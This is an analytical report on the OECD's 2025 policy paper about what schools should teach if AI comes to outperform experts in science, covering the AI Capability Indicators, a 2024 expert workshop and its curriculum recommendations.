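# The OECD's 2025 paper on what schools should teach in a future of powerful AI

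## What is the paper, and what had the OECD measured before it?

The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?* (2025) is a 14-page policy paper on how the school curriculum might change as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that gathers comparable data on its member countries' economies and public services. Its best-known work in education is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The paper is No. 20 in the Education Spotlights series, and this report calls it "the Spotlight". It describes a workshop that the OECD and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine ran in Washington on 9 and 10 September 2024. Seven American specialists in science education took part. The organisers asked them to suppose that AI would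 soon reason about science better than human experts, and to work out what schools should then teach.

The authors belong to AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS), a project at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. AIFS compares the capabilities of AI and robots with human skills and studies the implications for work and education. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists the paper under 23 May 2025. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, authorised the paper, which carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the member countries.

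The Spotlight is about whether AI should change the subject matter schools teach. The team thinks most writing on AI and schools is instead about how to teach and assess with AI, how to guard against its risks (bias, cheating, loss of privacy), or how to make pupils "AI literate". If machines come to do much of what adults now do at work and at home, some of what schools teach loses its old purpose. Calculators have already set off arguments about arithmetic drill, spell checkers about writing, and search engines about learning facts by heart. The team expects AI to have a far larger effect than these did, though the only work it cites for this is the OECD's own 2023 comparison of GPT with 15-year-olds on PISA.

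Curriculum makers everywhere have to decide what school is for, what students must learn, which content and experiences help them learn it, and in what order it should come. The team restates each of these for a world with capable AI. For the purposes of schooling, and for content and its order, the new version is simply "does AI change this, and how?" The question of what students must learn gets a finer treatment:

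- Which knowledge, skills and attitudes might AI soon attain?
- Which of them remain important for people even so, and why?
- Which new ones might people come to need?

Knowing that a machine can do something does not settle whether a child should learn it. The team accepts that choosing the aims of school means taking a position on values, which measurement cannot settle. But what AI can do is a question of fact, and the people behind the Spotlight had been trying to answer it since 2016.

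### Testing AI with questions written for adults

Stuart Elliott, who leads AIFS, took a doctorate in economics at MIT and then trained in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon. The project reflects both fields, using a psychologist's tests to address a labour economist's question about which human skills will still be in demand. According to the OECD's *Stuart Elliott* profile page, he has also led studies of educational tests and of science assessment at the National Academies, which helps to explain the choice of co-host for the workshop.

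Elliott started with PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in literacy and numeracy and reports their proficiency on a scale from below Level 1 to Level 5. In a 2016 pilot, he had computer scientists judge whether the AI of the day could answer each PIAAC question. A question counted as solved if the majority thought AI could answer it. AI's score was the share of questions solved, which could be compared with adults' scores. Elliott published the results in 2017 as *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, and AIFS grew out of that report.

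The team repeated the exercise in 2021, and the OECD published the comparison in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts now expected AI to answer 80% of the literacy questions correctly, up from 55% five years earlier. That put AI close to adults at Level 3, and 90% of adults are at that level or below. The OECD wrote that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, which is slightly generous because the 90% includes adults at Level 3, whom AI would only roughly match.

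AI did less well in numeracy, and the method was less reliable there. The majority view was that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions, but the experts had split five against five, and with a panel that evenly divided, one change of mind can flip a question from unsolved to solved. The 2021 figure was also lower than the 2016 one. The team rightly judged a real decline implausible, since AI systems had not become worse at arithmetic in the meantime. The drop reflects the panel's judgments, and perhaps how its members understood the task. The OECD therefore gave a wide range for numeracy, estimating that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults.

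These are carefully collected opinions about AI, not test results, and they date from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The same experts forecast that AI would be able to solve both tests in full by 2026, a prediction that Media and Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication* highlighted in its summary.

That year has come. The OECD's nearest evidence is from PISA. By June 2025, the AIFS team treated it as common knowledge in the OECD's *From PISA to AI* that ChatGPT beats most students on that test. PISA is a different test for a younger group, and beating most students is a weaker achievement than answering every question, so the result supports the direction of the forecast but doesn't confirm the part about "the whole of both tests". Still, it would be surprising if the models of late 2026 had much trouble with questions meant for a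 cross-section of adults, so excessive optimism looks like the least likely error for the panel to have made.

### Nine scales from simple tools to human equivalence

Literacy and numeracy are a small part of what people do all day. A high score on either doesn't show whether AI can manage a classroom of rowdy children, lay a roof tile or negotiate a contract, to use the team's examples. AI researchers have thousands of benchmarks, or standard tests, but few people outside the field can interpret them. For example, OpenAI's o1 model scores 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, but a minister of education can't tell from that score which human abilities the model can match.

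To find something better, AIFS reviewed existing classifications of skills and the tests that go with them between 2019 and 2021. It then tried out several sources of evidence, including expert judgements of AI's performance on education tests and on complex tasks from real occupations (Staneva, 2023, *Overview*). This work led to the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in beta on 3 June 2025, eleven days after the Spotlight.

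The indicators are nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 stands for problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving a web page by keyword, and level 5 stands for the full human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Five of the computer scientists whom Staneva thanks for judging the PIAAC questions in the earlier work later co-wrote one of the scales: Anthony Cohn, Kenneth Forbus, Arthur Graesser, Yvette Graham and José Hernández-Orallo. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta release.

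The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the framework measures broad capabilities rather than job tasks, the usual unit in labour economics. A modern economy contains tens of thousands of tasks, and most draw on several abilities, which AI may have to very different degrees. The framework's nine abilities are few enough to follow. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale that ends at human level should stay useful as AI improves.

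AI's rating on a scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Where good tests exist, the rating rests on them. Elsewhere it rests on competitions, on close study of individual systems, or on expert opinion. The OECD gave these ratings:

| Scale | AI's level | Systems or evidence behind the rating | A task one level further up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as those in ChatGPT | Dialogue that depends on context and web-scale knowledge |
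| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Taking turns with others at an intersection |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning and logic programs | Science or maths problems put in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Recent generative models; the game-playing program AlphaZero | A wedding speech that is funny, personal and fitting |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Doing paperwork and noticing which attachments are missing |
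| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Household work in changing surroundings |
| Vision | 3 | A sample of 120 computer-vision applications | Seeing well enough to do varied kitchen jobs |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Hospital work that combines transport and cleaning |

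The problem-solving scale is the closest to the Spotlight's subject, and it illustrates how the levels work. At level 1 a system solves structured problems stated in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints. At level 2 the problem is stated in the field's conventional vocabulary, and the system must reason about how a situation might develop as well as calculate. At level 3 the system solves word problems, so it must first turn a situation described in ordinary language into a model. At level 4 it must notice an unstated problem in a complicated social setting and find an approach. Level 5 adds problems that cut across fields and affect one another.

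Language models don't fit this scale well. The OECD rated them at level 3 for accepting problems in everyday language, but only at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle reliably. It placed older symbolic programs, which cannot read a word problem, above them at level 2. A single rating per scale doesn't show this unevenness, which is what made AI hard to judge in 2024.

The larger problem is that the ratings are out of date. The team finalised them in November 2024 and left "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for the next edition. Those models are most relevant to the problem-solving scale, so the rating that matters most for science teaching is also the one that dated fastest. Some of the level descriptions have aged too. In the example for level 5 in metacognition, an assistant must find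 a file whose name has something to do with an eclipse and email it to someone, deciding how close a match is close enough. This is an odd example of the highest level of human self-knowledge, and in 2026 it seems like a routine task for an AI agent.

The team acknowledges other weaknesses. Researchers have decades of tests for language and vision but very few for creativity and social interaction. The developer of the manipulation scale found no benchmarks that comprehensively cover levels 4 and 5. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so level 4 may be more impressive on one scale than on another. This affects any attempt to add the scales up.

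The OECD planned to update the ratings for the first time at the beginning of 2026. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, the team still called the indicators a beta version. Its two priorities for the year were to keep the indicators up to date and to link the scales to jobs. For the first, it asked outsiders for benchmarks and evaluations.

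### From the scales to jobs, and from jobs to lessons

The link comes from comparing the level that a job, or a single task within it, requires on each of the nine scales with the level AI has reached. If AI meets every requirement, full automation is technically possible. If it meets only some, a person is more likely to work with AI and supply the abilities it lacks.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* compares AI's abilities with the demands of a task from O*NET, the US database of about 900 occupations: adapting teaching methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. The team rates the task at level 5 in language, because a teacher who does it well has to explain things clearly to children of different backgrounds and abilities. Problem solving is at level 4, because the teacher must work out what is keeping a particular child or group from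 understanding and find a way round it. Social interaction is at level 5, because the teacher must at the same time build rapport, read emotional cues and keep the class engaged. AI's beta ratings are 3, 2 and 2, so it falls short by two levels in language, two in problem solving and three in social interaction.

The team calls these judgements tentative. They apply to the whole task, done as well as a good teacher does it. A chatbot can rewrite a passage for weaker readers without being close to level 5 in social interaction, so AI can do a useful share of the work even when the gap is large. To apply the method beyond one example, the team proposed to survey people who know a representative sample of jobs, then use statistical inference and AI to extend their judgements to the remaining occupations and tasks.

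When the chapter came out in 2025, the OECD had not yet applied the indicators systematically. It first did so in 2026, in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper that maps the nine scales to occupations and computes an "AI Capability Gap" for each. A small gap means that current AI is close to what the occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend on judgement, dealing with people or irregular physical work have larger gaps.

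Cooks and factory workers rank near the top of a list of jobs exposed to AI, even though the OECD's beta ratings put robots only at level 2. This is probably because the index is a total over nine scales. An occupation that requires little on most of them will have a small total, even if the one thing it does require is something robots do badly. This is one good reason to heed the OECD's warning against reading the measure as a forecast of job losses.

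Schools set learning goals partly according to what students will do as adults at work, at home and in their communities. The OECD argues that if AI can do many of those things, some goals may become less relevant while others, "like creativity or ethical judgement", may become more so. The scales are meant to show where such a shift is technically feasible, and each society would then decide whether it wants one.

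The method is least developed here. The worked example covers what teachers do, and the team has no equivalent for what pupils should learn. The choice of creativity is also hard to reconcile with the ratings. AI was rated at level 3 on creativity, as high as on any scale and higher than on social interaction or handling objects. If schools should teach what AI does badly, the beta indicators support teaching those two skills ahead of creativity. There may be excellent reasons to teach creativity anyway, but they would have to come from something other than these ratings.

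### The workshop came before the ratings

The seven experts who met in Washington in September 2024 had none of this. Their workshop took place two months before the team finalised the ratings and nine months before it published the scales. The Spotlight came out between those two events, when the beta version had been announced but not released. The workshop was partly a rehearsal, meant to help the OECD learn how curriculum specialists might use such indicators once they existed.

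The organisers wrote a scenario instead of using ratings. In it, AI soon exceeds experts in scientific reasoning but remains weaker in physical and some social tasks. They drew on the work then under way on the scales and deliberately went beyond it. The conclusions in the Spotlight therefore depend on that assumption, not on the levels in the table above. If the organisers had waited and used the beta ratings, they would have asked the experts to plan science lessons around language models that could read a word problem but not reliably solve it.

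## What kind of AI did the workshop imagine?

The workshop carried out a plan from the year before. Elliott announced in 2023, in *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, that AIFS would ask education researchers how learning goals and standards might change if AI performed at a high level in one subject, such as science. He also planned a study of teaching as an occupation and another of educational goals beyond preparing students for the labour market.

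A thought experiment made sense because curricula have to serve people long after they are written. A child who was six when the workshop met will be looking for a first job in the second half of the 2030s. The OECD didn't yet have finished ratings, and even those would have described only the AI of 2024. A scenario also spared participants a debate about what AI can do, which the organisers neither expected nor required them to be experts on.

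The seven experts met for a day and a half, and some of them wrote short papers beforehand. Two had contributed to the National Academies' 2012 framework for school science, so for those two the meeting was partly a chance to reconsider their own work. The group's backgrounds ranged from cognitive science to museum education. Helen Quinn is a particle physicist, Victor Lee leads Stanford's work on AI and education, and Noah Feinstein is a professor of both curriculum and sociology.

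Four observers attended on behalf of the people who might use the results. Three came from American organisations that fund or study education. The fourth was Morten Rosenkvist, a director at Norway's Directorate for Education and Training, who opened with the policymaker's view. Countries usually write curricula by consensus, which includes everyone but takes years, and he wanted "good solutions now rather than great solutions later".

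### What AI can and cannot do in the scenario

The scenario is one paragraph long. Its first and boldest claim is that, in the "relatively near future", AI can do all scientific reasoning and problem solving better than both the average person and the expert. The change also comes soon enough to affect the job prospects of most students now at school.

In the future the workshop imagined, robots still fall short of people in physical tasks, and AI is weak in social situations that depend on having a body and senses. It probably couldn't comfort a frightened patient in person, though it might manage a typed conversation. The organisers were less sure about everyday reasoning outside science, where problems have little structure, and wrote only that limits "may" remain there.

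From these limits they concluded that full employment would stay "economically viable". Most jobs mix scientific reasoning with other tasks, and an employer can't fully automate a job if AI can do only part of it, so many jobs would survive. People would lose the scientific part of their work because they could no longer compete with AI on it.

This reasoning matches the scheme in Elliott's chapter. He divides the abilities people use at work into basic capabilities, which schools teach to everyone; professional capabilities, which people learn for an occupation; and common capabilities, such as moving about, talking and handling objects, which people acquire mostly without schooling. He argued that large numbers of people are likely to lose their work only if AI advances quickly on all three. In the organisers' scenario, AI has the scientific part of the basic and professional capabilities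 but lacks much of the common ones. On Elliott's account, that combination could reduce the need for formal education but is unlikely to put large numbers of people out of work.

That was a sensible choice for a meeting about the curriculum, since mass unemployment would have taken over the discussion. But "viable" is a weak word, because the scenario leaves out wages and whether a chemist who is no longer paid to reason would want the job that remains.

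### A patient who hardly ever sees a doctor

The OECD also sent the participants ten vignettes, short stories about scientific and engineering tasks that such an AI had transformed. The one printed in the Spotlight is about Jane, who has type 1 diabetes, anxiety and a rare allergy to sesame seeds.

In Jane's world, AI handles prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Her AI assistant monitors her vital signs and blood sugar, reads her medical records and checks that her treatment is working. It worked out from her symptoms and recent changes in her diet that she was allergic to sesame, which saved her from a serious hospital stay. It also coaches her through stressful moments and gets the latest medical findings from a national healthcare AI called AIsclepius.

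Medical staff still carry out some tests and operations and treat wounds and fractures. Jane has needed such help twice in five years, both times from Joe, a certified nurse with two decades of experience. Joe dresses minor wounds, runs an arthritis group every other Tuesday and knows how to put patients at ease. He does most of this without AI. When he sees a rare condition, an app explains what to do.

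Joe needs to know procedures, especially for emergencies, when there is no time to look things up. According to the OECD's notes on the vignette, people in his position no longer need to understand complex concepts or advanced knowledge from the sciences behind healthcare. A nurse today studies physiology and pharmacology partly to notice when an instruction is wrong. Joe doesn't need to do this, because the app is assumed to be "always a reliable source". That assumption removes one of the better reasons for teaching him science.

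Jane also goes to an anxiety support group about twice a month. Her assistant often helps with the same problems, but people still do some of this work because she likes talking to others who have them too.

The OECD adapted Jane from a vignette by Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. In the original, Jane's assistant contacts her physician, with her permission, if her anxiety or depression passes a set level, and it prepares summaries for her visits. Joe and AIsclepius do not appear in that version. The OECD team replaced the doctor with a nurse who needs little science, so it invented the detail that matters most for the curriculum.

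### A pandemic at level 3

In June 2025 the OECD published another vignette adapted from the same roadmap to illustrate its AI Capability Indicators. In it, a contagious disease carried by mosquitoes spreads around the world in a hot summer. AI spots the outbreak by combining scattered data and recommends that the authorities declare a pandemic. It models the spread, runs experiments across dozens of robotic laboratories and suggests how the virus might work. Human teams test the leading hypotheses in mice. AI uses their results to find a link to a rare neurological condition and proposes a treatment. A vaccine follows, and the disease is under control within days.

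In Gil and Selman's version, AI systems carry out the mouse experiments and scientists discover the neurological link. The OECD reversed these roles. It changed Jane's story in much the same way, so that AI does the thinking and Joe handles the bandages.

The AI in the pandemic example has nearly the same profile as the AI in the workshop's scenario: strong in science, medicine and engineering, weaker in social and ethical reasoning, and only moderately good at physical work. Yet the OECD places it at level 3 of 5 on the problem-solving scale. The top of that scale depends more on social ability than on harder science. By level 5, a system has to handle ethical conflicts, form long-term relationships and notice problems like bullying.

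The workshop treated its imagined AI as a startling prospect, but the OECD's scale puts it about one level above existing systems, which the team rated at 2. The pandemic vignette doesn't fit its level, which makes this less reassuring. The OECD compares the scientific problems at level 3 to word problems on standardised tests. Finding out how a new virus works and designing a vaccine in days is far harder, and the problem doesn't come already formulated. Either the vignette belongs at a higher level or the scale has too little room for scientific ability above that of a good examinee. The second seems more likely, because a curriculum planner can't learn much about either exam questions or medical breakthroughs from a level that covers both.

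### The objections, and what the participants assumed instead

Some participants doubted the scenario's main premise, that AI could solve scientific and engineering problems as well as people. They asked whether it could ever devise an innovative theory, such as a "new" string theory. (String theory is an attempt to describe all particles and forces in one framework.) The organisers replied that the scenario was speculative and meant only as a starting point. They added that computer scientists disagree about how far AI will go, but that the field doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can.

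That is enough to justify a thought experiment, which only needs a possible future, but it doesn't show that this future is near. The OECD's own specialists were cautious on this point, writing in the chapter on the indicators that language models seem unable to produce work that advances human thought.

The participants also found the scenario's society too simple. Everyone has work, and the gains from AI seem to reach people like Jane without a struggle. They argued that in practice, interest groups with different ideologies will fight over how to regulate AI, and that people start from unequal positions. They also objected that the scenario kept the divisions between primary and secondary school and between formal and informal learning, although AI might change both. They found the vignettes optimistic for similar reasons. This may be partly because the vignettes come from a roadmap in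 which Gil and Selman argue for sustained federal spending on AI research, and so naturally focus on the benefits.

The organisers' answer on this side was thinner. Calling the scenario speculative excuses its simplicity, but it doesn't explain why they offered only one future, and a pleasant one. The group agreed to treat the scenario as a provocation and wrote five assumptions of its own:

1. AI will become much more present in daily life, and many people will deal with it directly.
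2. People will go on arguing about which uses of AI are legal and ethical.
3. AI will largely take over many tasks that people now do in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).
4. STEM labour markets will change substantially.
5. AI will come between people and some scientific knowledge, but science will keep its role in social and community life.

To these they added worries about AI's environmental cost, social inequality, democratic control over science and the role of human teachers.

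The new list is easier to believe than the old scenario, and its writers had to accept much less. It replaces "all" scientific reasoning with "many tasks". It also drops full employment, the claim that AI surpasses experts, and the idea that people can't compete with AI at scientific work. Someone who thinks AI will never rival a good scientist could accept all five items. This weakens the workshop as a test of the OECD's original question, because the experts could discuss the curriculum without accepting that machines would be better at science than they were.

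The experts' advice for later workshops addressed some of this. They asked for several alternative futures, and for two or three vignettes written with specialists in the field instead of ten written for them. They also wanted clearer tasks, since at times they hadn't known whether they were supposed to discuss using AI to improve teaching. One participant pointed to research on involving the public in science, which recommends allowing time to negotiate the aims, admitting what is uncertain, making clear which decisions are open, and alternating between dangers and opportunities. The group thought similar meetings would be useful in other countries and subjects. Rosenkvist called this workshop good training for a discussion that "is new and we do not yet know how to have".

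### The scenario and the AI of late 2026

Two years later, AI comes closest to the scenario in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Experts had tried to settle both conjectures and failed. Anyone at the workshop who doubted that AI could solve hard problems as well as people was wrong about this kind of problem.

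The doubt about string theory concerns a different task from proving a conjecture. A conjecture is already a precise statement, and a computer can check each step of a proof. To devise a physical theory, a scientist has to choose the concepts, decide which facts need explaining and derive predictions that experiments can test. A proof about waves is not an example of that, though it does make it risky to use the word "ever".

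Outside mathematics, the evidence is good but further from "all". OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes laboratory tests in which proteins designed by a general-purpose model showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Someone still had to make the proteins and test them. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology to this dependence on laboratory work. In an experimental science, limited physical skill also slows down reasoning, although the scenario treats the two as separate abilities.

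The record on whole research tasks is more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In November it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the agents' 79% success rate at monitoring with a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models. These figures cover AI research at one company, and they don't show AI surpassing experts across science. But the share of tasks completed doubled in seven months, which makes it look reasonable to set the scenario within the school years of today's children.

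The limits on physical and social ability have held up better. *The OECD AI exposure measure* puts firefighters, psychiatrists, ophthalmologists and anaesthetists among the occupations furthest from current AI, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, which gives dexterity in unpredictable surroundings as one reason. This evidence is less direct, because the measure is not a new test of robots. It also seems to conflict with Jane's story, in which doctors have almost disappeared. But the measure scores whole occupations, so a profession can score as safe and still lose the part that took ten years to learn. In the story, AI makes the diagnosis and a nurse does the rest of the doctor's work.

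Whether people can still compete at scientific work depends on cost as well as ability. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. The company pays for this on top of salaries, and it wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. For now, AI at OpenAI is adding to scientists' work more than it is replacing scientists.

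Young mathematicians are less confident. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. These answers are expectations, and only a count of posts filled and cut would show whether universities have acted on the same view.

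## What did the experts say students should learn in science?

The seven experts in Washington quickly agreed that school science should produce "competent outsiders", people who are not scientists but who can understand scientific information, use it and judge how good it is. A competent outsider can read about a clinical trial, ask her doctor sensible questions and notice when an advertisement misuses the result. This goal gives schools a reason to teach scientific reasoning even if fewer of today's pupils will earn a living from it.

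The group also agreed on a longer statement, which calls scientific literacy a fundamental right and hopes for students who are flexible, creative, socially aware and curious. Few people would object to that, and few could plan a lesson from it. The four goals that followed are more useful:

1. Students should understand how science knows things: where its knowledge comes from, how to evaluate it, and how a scientific question differs from a social, economic or theological one.
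2. They should be able to take part in civic life, which means seeing how scientific knowledge informs public decisions and where it runs out, as it does when people disagree about values.
3. They should find meaning and joy in science, and come to think of themselves as people who like learning new things.
4. They should understand AI critically, as a set of tools with particular strengths and limits, and know how far to trust it and how to use it safely and ethically.

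The OECD team concedes that readers will recognise most of these goals from their existing curricula. Its main claim is that AI, by changing jobs, may shift the emphasis among existing goals without creating wholly new ones. The experts thought school science had long served the minority headed for careers in science and engineering. They said schools sorted pupils by perceived ability, sometimes openly and sometimes by rewarding memorisation and rushing through too many topics. Governments could defend this because the economy needed scientists. If AI takes over much of the work in these careers, that defence weakens, and schools can give higher priority to goals that serve every pupil. The experts didn't know how much AI would change these jobs, but they thought a bigger change would give schools more room to shift their priorities.

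AI plays a small part in this argument. It removes an obstacle, but the reasons for teaching curiosity or civic judgement already existed. The argument also skips a difficulty in the organisers' scenario, where AI does all scientific reasoning better than experts. Judging scientific information is itself scientific reasoning, so the experts would need to explain why a competent outsider shouldn't just ask AI. Two decent answers are that someone has to decide which AI to believe, and that public decisions involve values as well as facts. The experts didn't have to give an answer because they had replaced the scenario with milder assumptions.

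### Systems before disciplines

For content, the group relied on the framework for school science that the National Academies published in 2012. The framework has eight practices, such as asking questions, planning investigations and arguing from evidence. It also has seven cross-cutting concepts that appear in every field, such as cause and effect or the flow of energy, and 13 core ideas that belong to particular disciplines, such as heredity or the Earth's place in the universe. Students are supposed to learn the practices, concepts and core ideas together and build on them from year to year.

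The experts would give more weight to the cross-cutting concepts and less to the core ideas. One participant said that "which science students learn may matter less than how they learn it." The experts still wanted schools to introduce everyone to major theories such as evolution, public issues such as climate change, and things nobody sees in daily life, such as molecules. But they no longer expected every student to cover every discipline exhaustively.

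Their alternative was to "think in terms of systems rather than disciplines". These could be ecological and biological systems, Earth and space systems, or systems people have designed. A class studying its local river, for instance, would need some chemistry for the water quality, biology for the fish and physics for the flow. It could go further into whichever of these the teacher and students found worthwhile.

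The experts wanted schools to strengthen two kinds of reasoning that help students understand systems with many interacting parts. Probabilistic reasoning means judging how likely different outcomes are given what one knows, such as how likely a river is to flood after a wet autumn. Covariational reasoning means working out how one quantity changes as another does, such as how the oxygen in water changes as the temperature rises. Students would also learn that scientific models are approximations that can be wrong and that people can improve. For example, they could see how far off a flood forecast was by comparing it with the river's actual level.

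The experts added social science because people are part of most systems worth studying. Whether a flood becomes a disaster depends on who built on the flood plain and who had the power to stop them. The experts suggested teaching about power structures and the known biases in how people process information and make decisions.

That is a lot to add to a curriculum the experts already thought was too broad. They didn't name any topics to drop, and dropping topics is usually the hard part of curriculum reform.

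### A unit on sound, taught two ways

The experts were most critical of the practices, or of how schools taught them. They thought that in many classrooms the practices had become routines that students performed for their own sake. A future competent outsider doesn't need to reproduce the exact methods of professional scientists. The experts wanted lessons built on two questions, "how does this work?" and "how do you know?" Younger children might ask why a bicycle is shaped the way it is. Older ones would study problems like climate change, including the ethics and the public arguments.

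The Spotlight's example is a unit on sound. In the usual version, the teacher starts from the idea that sound is a wave travelling through a medium. Students watch sugar jump on a sheet of plastic wrap when someone strikes a drum nearby. They listen to a timer ringing inside a glass jar, and the sound stops once the air is removed. Both experiments are good for teaching about frequency, amplitude and how waves travel, but a student can do them without knowing why the teacher wanted them done.

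In the other version, the unit starts with noise in the students' neighbourhood. They ask how sound gets from the highway to their homes, and which materials would reduce it. The same physics can then help answer their questions. The jar shows that sound needs something to travel through. The sugar shows that sound can shake a solid, which helps to explain how it gets through a window. Comparing materials means measuring loudness, which leads to amplitude. Frequency may not come up unless somebody wonders why the rumble of a lorry gets through a wall when the hiss of its tyres doesn't, so a teacher who needs the class to learn about it will have to steer the discussion that way.

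Neither version involves AI. Brian Reiser, one of the seven experts, published the approach with colleagues in 2021. In 2019, the National Academies' *Science and Engineering for Grades 6-12* advised teachers to choose phenomena that interest students, including locally relevant ones.

### Pupil choice and standardised tests

The experts also wanted to organise school more loosely to make room for students' questions. They saw subject boundaries and year groups as barriers, and wanted closer links between school and learning elsewhere in the community. Each student could choose from a varied but structured set of options, or a class could discuss what to study next.

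Prescriptive national standards and standardised tests make this harder. The experts still saw assessment as a useful way to map what students know and what resources they have, so that schools and governments can decide what to do next. A ministry might find that hard to accept, because a common test can't fairly compare two schools that teach different science, and the ministry loses one way of noticing that one of them teaches it badly. The experts objected to tracking, but choice can also sort pupils, because children with well-informed parents may well choose better routes. The Spotlight doesn't propose a way to prevent that.

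The experts thought science teachers could learn about motivation and joy from arts education. But they worried that science would lose priority if people came to see it as a liberal art, something they study to broaden their minds. Science has its place in the timetable partly because people believe it leads to economic growth and jobs.

This deserves more than the two sentences it gets in the paper. As AI takes over more scientific work, schools become freer to teach science for its own sake, but the economic case for laboratories and teaching hours weakens. A government could therefore accept everything the experts said about AI and jobs and respond by cutting science teaching.

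### How much of this comes from AI?

Three of the experts' four goals, and nearly all the content, would still apply without AI. The OECD team writes that the experts had favoured curiosity and a basic grasp of how science works irrespective of AI. The seven experts also already wanted school science to be less vocational, and they reached the same conclusion after imagining a future with fewer scientific jobs. They may well be right, but because they held this view beforehand, their agreement is weak evidence about what AI requires.

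People with other commitments might have reasoned differently from the same premise. An engineering professor could argue that when AI does the routine analysis, the remaining human engineers need deeper training to catch its mistakes. None of the seven experts had the job of making that case. They all worked in American science education, and their job titles suggest that none was a practising schoolteacher.

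The goals are not uniquely American. The PISA 2025 science test covered pupils' ability to use scientific knowledge and evidence to make informed decisions, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. That is close to a definition of the competent outsider. It suggests that the aim would suit other countries, though it is also further evidence that the aim isn't new. The proposals on choice and testing might suit other countries less well, since they respond to problems the experts saw in American schools.

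Royce and Bennett (2025) list the Spotlight among eight developments for science teachers in *The Top Takeaways From 2024–2025*, on the website of the National Science Teaching Association, the American body for science teachers. They credit the OECD with redesigning the curriculum around people and AI complementing each other, and with stressing metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. Royce is a past president of the association, but the piece carries a notice that the views are the writers' own, and the association has not endorsed the Spotlight.

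The Spotlight includes learning when to trust AI, but it doesn't discuss metacognition. Royce and Bennett also want schools to put more weight on experimental design, whereas the experts worried about students copying professional scientists. Royce and Bennett's summary is a reasonable programme for teaching science alongside AI, but it is more about AI than the workshop's programme.

### Does inquiry teaching work?

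Much of the workshop's advice depends on inquiry, in which students work something out by investigating it. The alternative is direct, or explicit, instruction, in which a teacher explains an idea and shows how to use it before students try. Researchers have argued about the two for decades. The latest dispute began in 2022, when Lin Zhang, Paul Kirschner, William Cobern and John Sweller declared an "evidence crisis" in science education policy.

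The critics complained that the people who write science standards rely on studies of whole teaching programmes. A programme may combine inquiry with new technology and extra teacher training, so its success doesn't show that inquiry was the cause. Controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, and large surveys gave inquiry much less support, and the critics thought policymakers had ignored both.

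Thirteen researchers replied in *Let's talk evidence* (De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023). They accused the critics of picking a few favourable experiments, and cited reviews that pool many. One review of 164 studies found that students who explored without help learned less than students who received explicit instruction, but those who explored with help learned more. Another pooled 37 experiments and found an overall advantage for inquiry, which was larger when teachers guided it.

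The surveys are also weaker evidence against inquiry than they first appear. In the 2015 PISA data, students who reported more inquiry in class tended to score lower in science. But De Jong and colleagues point out that the relation is curved, with some inquiry associated with higher scores and a great deal with lower ones. In one analysis of the strongest and weakest performers, guided inquiry was associated with higher scores in all 16 regions that used it. These findings rely on students' own reports of what happens in lessons, so they can't establish cause and effect.

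The critics' rejoinder rests on a theory of memory. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and a beginner who has to search for a solution uses up that capacity. Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*, cite many randomised experiments in which beginners learned more from studying worked solutions than from solving the problems themselves. This advantage shrinks as students gain knowledge and can eventually reverse. Sweller and colleagues also fairly criticise the other side for having no theory of why inquiry should work. However, their claim that De Jong et al. relied solely on programme studies is unfair, because that paper has a section on controlled studies.

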